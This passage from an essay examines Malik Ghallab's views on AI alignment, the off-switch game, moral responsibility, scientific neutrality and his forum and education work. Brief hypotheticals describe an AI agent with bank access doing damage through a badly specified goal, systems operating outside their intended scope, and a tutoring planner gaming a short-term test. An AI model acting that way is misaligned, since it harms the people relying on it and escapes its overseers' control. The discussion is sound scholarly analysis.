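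The Declaration is not an ideal example. A government that tortures prisoners usually denies it, which suggests that it knows the standard. A machine could learn the standard from the text and treat the torture as a violation. Cases where rights conflict, such as privacy and public safety, are harder because the text does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

Ghallab cites Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) as an example of the ambition he doubts, but Russell's proposal has an answer to part of the objection. Russell wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. They would treat human behaviour as evidence of what people want rather than simply copy it. Their uncertainty would give them a reason to ask people about their preferences and to let people switch them off.

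An invented example shows why. A household robot is considering throwing out a box of old letters. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner would be glad, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that she would be upset, worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops it whenever she would be upset. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once unless she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues developed this reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). On this account, an alignment method can tolerate a fair amount of human inconsistency.

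But the robot needs to know roughly how often she is wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot infer both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, even if it chooses the simplest explanation. An owner who keeps letters for thirty years without opening them may treasure them or may just be putting off a chore. To tell the difference, the machine needs further assumptions about people, which somebody has to choose. So Ghallab still has a good objection, though it is narrower than the one he started with.

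Companies do not train today's language models quite as Russell proposes, and the evidence on their methods is mixed. Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, is a specification in Ghallab's sense. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on documents about the constitution improved the behaviour of older Claude models, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not help in separate audits.

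So a model can apply a lesson to situations quite unlike its training, which is more than Ghallab's argument would suggest. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings come from Anthropic, which trains Claude. Even the more encouraging one is a test result about particular models and falls far short of alignment by construction.

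### Moral choice and the responsibility gap

Ghallab finds it even less credible that machines could make their own moral choices. This argument also appears only in the long version of the note. He writes that machines have no intrinsic motives, desires or feelings, so moral choices have no meaning for them. He calls "ethics by design" potentially very misleading because techniques cannot settle our ethical choices. People should improve verification, but they remain responsible for how they design, use and deploy AI.

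Some philosophers require less for moral agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders count something as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, can adapt the rules by which it does so, and can cause moral good or harm. This functional test does not require feelings, so software that allocates hospital beds and learns from the results could qualify.

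Floridi and Sanders's view conflicts less with Ghallab's than it seems to, because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a harm, in which case it may need correcting or disconnecting, and responsible if it deserves blame. A hospital could hold the bed-allocating software accountable by withdrawing it, and the managers who bought it could still be to blame. The two sides do disagree about whether moral agency requires motives and feelings. Ghallab asserts that it does but does not argue for this at length.

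The more serious challenge is to his claim that responsibility stays with people. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The maker of a machine that learns after it leaves the factory may be unable to do either. If the bed-allocating software slowly learns to turn away patients with complicated conditions, perhaps no programmer wrote that rule and no manager knew of it.

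CNRS News reports a view close to Ghallab's, that when a driverless car has to choose between two victims, the person who defined its behaviour makes the decision, never the system. This view works well for a rule that someone wrote but less well for learned behaviour, and the same article explains that programmers often encounter behaviour they had not considered.

Ghallab's wording suggests a reply, since he places responsibility in design, use and deployment. The managers may not have foreseen which patients the software would turn away, but they could foresee that software which keeps learning might change, and they chose to use it without checking. A dog owner is in a similar position when the dog bites someone. This reasoning seems enough to decide who should pay compensation and who should have monitored the system. It explains blame less well if the hospital did monitor the software,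 followed the best available methods and still missed the problem. In 2019 Ghallab listed the verification of systems that keep learning as an open problem, so by his own account the best available methods cannot yet fully verify such software.

### Ghallab's view of machine control in 2019 and 2026

In 2019, Ghallab listed the "singularity" among the public's unfounded fears about AI. He also listed the prospect of machines with intentions, emotions or consciousness that might take control of humans, which he called "currently improbable".

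In the abstract for a February 2026 seminar, *The Alignment Problem in AI* (Ghallab, 2026), Ghallab writes that part of the alignment problem consists of classical safety and security issues, which machine learning, natural interaction, advanced cognitive abilities and "low controllability" make quite specific. He says there is also an ethical alignment problem, which is still open, and that autonomous agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) makes it more critical.

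These statements are compatible. A system can behave in ways nobody wants without having emotions or trying to take control, as Chatila's robot did when it rammed the object on the table. In the abstract, Ghallab neither mentions the singularity nor withdraws what he wrote in 2019. But his earlier wording tied the danger of losing control to machines with an inner life, and a system that is hard to control can be dangerous without one. An agent with access to a company's bank account could do serious damage by pursuing a badly specified goal.

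## The duties of scientists and Ghallab's part in public institutions

Ghallab thinks the scientists who developed the methods behind such an agent share responsibility for warning a company before it gives the agent access to its bank account. He accepts that AI researchers do not steer their field alone. But he has argued since 2019 that they are accountable for telling the public about the field's limits and risks, and that they have some say over what they work on.

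### The case against scientific neutrality

Many researchers think their job is only to contribute knowledge, and that society decides what to do with it. Ghallab grants that this idea of a neutral science is still appealing, but he argued in a few lines in 2019 that science and technology have become too intertwined, and move too fast, for it to hold.

The neutral view depends on a gap between a discovery and its use. A chemist who describes a new compound can leave its uses to others if years pass before a factory makes it, because regulators and doctors have time to examine it. In AI the gap can almost disappear. A team may publish a training method and release a model built with it on the same day, and a developer can put that model in an app the same week, so people are using it before society has decided anything about it.

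Ghallab also wrote that nobody can blame AI as a research field for its bad consequences, because so much depends on the circumstances in which people deploy it. Someone can have a duty without being to blame, so this need not be a return to neutrality. For example, a doctor who sees the first cases of an epidemic has to report them despite not having caused it.

The duties he derives are fairly modest. Researchers should study the likely uses of their work and the particular risks of each development. He says most AI publications describe the good their research could do, and few investigate the harm. Researchers should also tell the public what current systems cannot do, and use what freedom they have to choose socially useful topics. Braunschweig and Ghallab (2021) add, in their edited collection *Reflections on artificial intelligence for humanity*, that scientists can push their institutions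 to reward long-term work across disciplines.

The duty to foresee risks is hard to reconcile with Ghallab's case for social experiments, which assumes that nobody, including researchers, can predict the effects of a deployment. The duty makes more sense as a duty to investigate risks by trying a system on a small scale, publishing what went wrong and continuing to monitor the effects.

Knowing how a system works also reveals little about how it will affect society, as Ghallab's own expectation of substantial job losses suggests. He proposes that AI researchers and social scientists learn from each other and run experiments and simulations together. That seems right, but it implies that an AI researcher's claims about employment, when made without social scientists, deserve less trust than claims about software.

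### What neutrality protects

Some defenders of neutrality focus more on how scientists decide what is true than on how science is used. In *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, Stamenkovic (2023) argues that scientists should minimise the influence of non-scientific values when they accept or reject a claim, though he does not think they can eliminate it. He wants to keep findings reliable, respect the autonomy of the people who use them, and preserve public trust.

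This leaves room for most of what Ghallab asks. A researcher may study AI companions because she worries about lonely teenagers and still accept whatever the data show. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence justifies a warning. Suppose she puts the chance that an app makes its users lonelier at 30%. If she considers a missed harm four times as bad as a false alarm, she should warn people if the probability is above 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If she considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she should wait, even though the data are the same.

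A defender of neutrality can reasonably reply that the researcher can publish the 30% and let parents, schools and regulators apply their own thresholds. That respects their autonomy and fulfils Ghallab's duty to inform the public. Her values still have some influence, because she had to choose how to measure loneliness and when her data were good enough to give a figure.

The CNRS ethics committee, COMETS, took up the wider question on its own initiative. In its opinion *Entre liberté et responsabilité*, the committee finds no incompatibility in principle between researchers' public engagement and the norms of research. It agrees that scientists should distinguish facts from opinions, but considers it illusory to think they can shed their values altogether. This position only partly supports Ghallab, because it implies that researchers may speak out, whereas he thinks they have a duty to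 do so.

*Le savant et la politique* also describes "anti-woke" campaigns in the United States, with Florida as the example, as political censorship of teaching under the pretext of neutrality. It presents Cécile Laborde's proposal that universities owe the public a certain institutional reserve but must defend the conditions that make teaching and research possible. The duties Ghallab describes fall mainly on individuals, so his position is compatible with Laborde's. A university could stay out of a dispute over AI regulation while its researchers argue on both sides.

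Ghallab has since written a preprint on the subject, *Des valeurs en science : neutralité ou engagement ?* ("Values in science: neutrality or engagement?"), which LAAS-CNRS lists with the date 2027.

### Why integrative research is hard to do

Ghallab uses the term integrative research for work that joins several AI methods, or AI with other disciplines and the people affected, around a real problem. Suppose researchers want to use satellite images to help farmers in a dry region decide when to irrigate. They need a program that learns to recognise crops and dry soil, and a model that can reason about how each crop responds to water. They also need agronomists, and farmers who can tell them about practical limits, such as a pump that only works in the morning. Making the AI methods work together is a research problem in itself because they rest on different kinds of mathematics, and Ghallab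 insists that integrative research is not just "a matter of application".

He names several obstacles to integrative work besides the market's preference for quick returns. Universities tend to reward focused results in one discipline, and the usual publication metrics make integrative work risky for a career. A committee that counts papers will probably prefer someone who improved crop recognition on a standard dataset to someone who spent three seasons in the fields. Partners from different disciplines also have to learn each other's methods, and field tests are slow. Success ultimately depends on whether the irrigation improved, which is harder to write up than a formal property of an algorithm.

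His own research gives an idea of how long such work takes. He and three colleagues published a paper on an acting and planning engine in 2018, and the later system with RAE and UPOM did not run on a physical robot until 2025. That project combined methods within AI and robotics and did not involve farmers.

Braunschweig and Ghallab similarly complain that neither research nor industry offers enough incentive to assess risks, so there are many more studies of new techniques than of their risks. They also report that AI funding had grown by an average of 48% a year to over $70 billion worldwide.

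In 2022 Ghallab co-wrote a LAAS report on engineering research, *Réflexions sur la Recherche en Ingénierie*, with Lucie Baudouin, Elodie Chanthery and others. Engineering researchers elsewhere in Toulouse were also asking what their work was for, and more than 400 people attended a five-day meeting there in July 2022. Its organisers set out their conclusions in *Science en conscience, enjeux écologiques et de société* (Aimar, Charru and colleagues, 2023). Ghallab is not among the thirteen authors, but they share his worry about careers. They want institutions to stop penalising researchers who turn to climate problems, and they argue that competition for grants makes teams withhold information.

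Their remedy is stronger than Ghallab's. They propose ethics committees that would issue enforceable opinions on whether research programmes and the criteria for judging projects and staff serve climate and ecological goals. Scientific councils would still judge scientific quality. Such committees could put a duty to society into practice, which appeals to individual conscience often fail to do. But they could also overrule a scientist's judgement of what is worth studying, and Ghallab's argument relies on scientists having some freedom to make that judgement.

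### The Global Forum on AI for Humanity

Ghallab has done some of this public work himself. With Bertrand Braunschweig, then director of Inria's Saclay research centre, he organised the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. President Emmanuel Macron had announced the plan a year earlier. The two men co-chaired a programme committee of 35 people, including Stuart Russell, Raja Chatila and Ghallab's textbook co-author Paolo Traverso.

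In his interview with CNRS Le Journal, Ghallab said the forum would bring together nearly 450 participants from 24 countries, about 150 of them speakers. Most were academics, and the rest came from industry, civil society and government. He wanted specialists from engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences to reach a consensus on responsible AI. The programme followed the two aims of his 2019 paper and included poverty and access to education among the problems that AI might help solve.

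He also acknowledged that holding the forum in Paris reflected France's wish to position itself in AI research and economic development as well as in responsible AI. These aims can conflict. Braunschweig and Ghallab later wrote that economic competition drives AI forward but mostly serves short-term, narrow objectives, and that political initiatives partly depend on it. A forum that a government sponsors partly for economic reasons is an example.

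The forum's organisers and moderators wrote the resulting book, which has an introduction and 14 chapters on subjects including work, data governance and constitutional law. In their introduction, Braunschweig and Ghallab cite a UN initiative that had found uses for AI in about half of the 169 targets under the Sustainable Development Goals. They also argue that AI's risks grow with its impact and repeat Ghallab's point that regulation lags behind the technology.

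Their preface also lists questions the forum had discussed, including how to "restore human control over an AI system when it operates outside its intended scope". So although Ghallab dismissed fears of the singularity in 2019, the forum he organised that year was already treating loss of control as a practical problem.

### From the forum to GPAI

Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that the forum's recommendations were meant to be the first agenda for the working groups of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that the G7 countries and other partners were still negotiating. He said that GPAI's annual plenary meeting should take over from the forum the next year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea for GPAI, but he expected GPAI to work differently. He described a permanent secretariat relying on a body such as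 the OECD, a council of member states, and a steering committee of experts and government representatives.

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020. Its working group on responsible AI, which Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila co-chaired, had 30 members and seven observers that November. Ghallab is not on the group's list in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI* (2020) or the later list in *Working Group on Responsible AI*. His documented link with GPAI is through the forum and its book.

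Several people from the forum joined the group. Chatila, Genevieve Bell, Virginia Dignum and Russell had sat on the programme committee, and Russell became an observer. Amir Banifatemi, who co-wrote a chapter of the book, was first an observer and later a co-chair.

It is harder to tell whether the forum's recommendations shaped the group's work. In 2020 the group planned committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. These topics overlap considerably with the forum's concerns, but the forum and the group both drew on the UN's development goals, so the overlap could have arisen without the forum's influence. In its account of how it chose these themes, GPAI describes the group's own meetings and a review of existing initiatives by The Future Society, a consultant it had hired, but does not mention the forum.

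The group later published reports on subjects such as biodiversity, pandemics and recommender systems. By GPAI's own account, its experts' work on social media influenced the EU's AI Act. In 2024 GPAI joined the OECD in an integrated partnership, and it no longer updates its separate website. Ghallab had expected GPAI to rely on the OECD from the start, so this was a smaller change than it might seem.

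### His advice on AI in education

In May 2024 Ghallab spoke in Rabat at an event of Morocco's education council and EUNEC, a European network of such councils. He explained in *AI Principles* (2024) that software can adapt practice to each learner's level and progress, and can do so widely and cheaply, at least "in principle". He noted that intelligent tutoring systems attract strong industrial investment but that their assessment is "rather weak and partial". He listed teacher shortages and gaps in teacher training among the weaknesses AI might fill, and added "inadequately ?" in brackets.

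In one of his examples, a child teaches a small robot to read. The robot asks the child to find a word on a tablet, and in the opening test it picks the word whose answer will reveal the most about what the child can already read. This is a clever way to measure what the child knows, but it does not show that the child learns more with the robot than with a teacher or a book.

Ghallab also told the councils that pupils could no longer treat knowledge as a stable reference. The web gives them easy access to an enormous amount of knowledge, but mixed with so much noise that it becomes hard to tell from belief. Schools therefore need to help pupils assess and filter what they find. He returned to education in a 2026 preprint, *L'IA pour l'éducation : quelles remises en cause ?* ("AI for education: what does it call into question?").

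In the talk, Ghallab also applied his own speciality, planning, to education. A planner can treat a course as a network of timed tasks that leads a particular student to a learning goal. In a course on fractions, the task "add fractions with different denominators" might have the precondition that the student can find a common denominator. If a test shows that she can't, the system makes a new plan that starts from what she can do now, much as RAE looks for another method after a robot fails to grasp an object.

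Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good route. A planner that minimises the time a pupil needs to pass Friday's test may drop the revision that would help them remember fractions a year later, yet the planner would look successful in an evaluation that ends on Friday.
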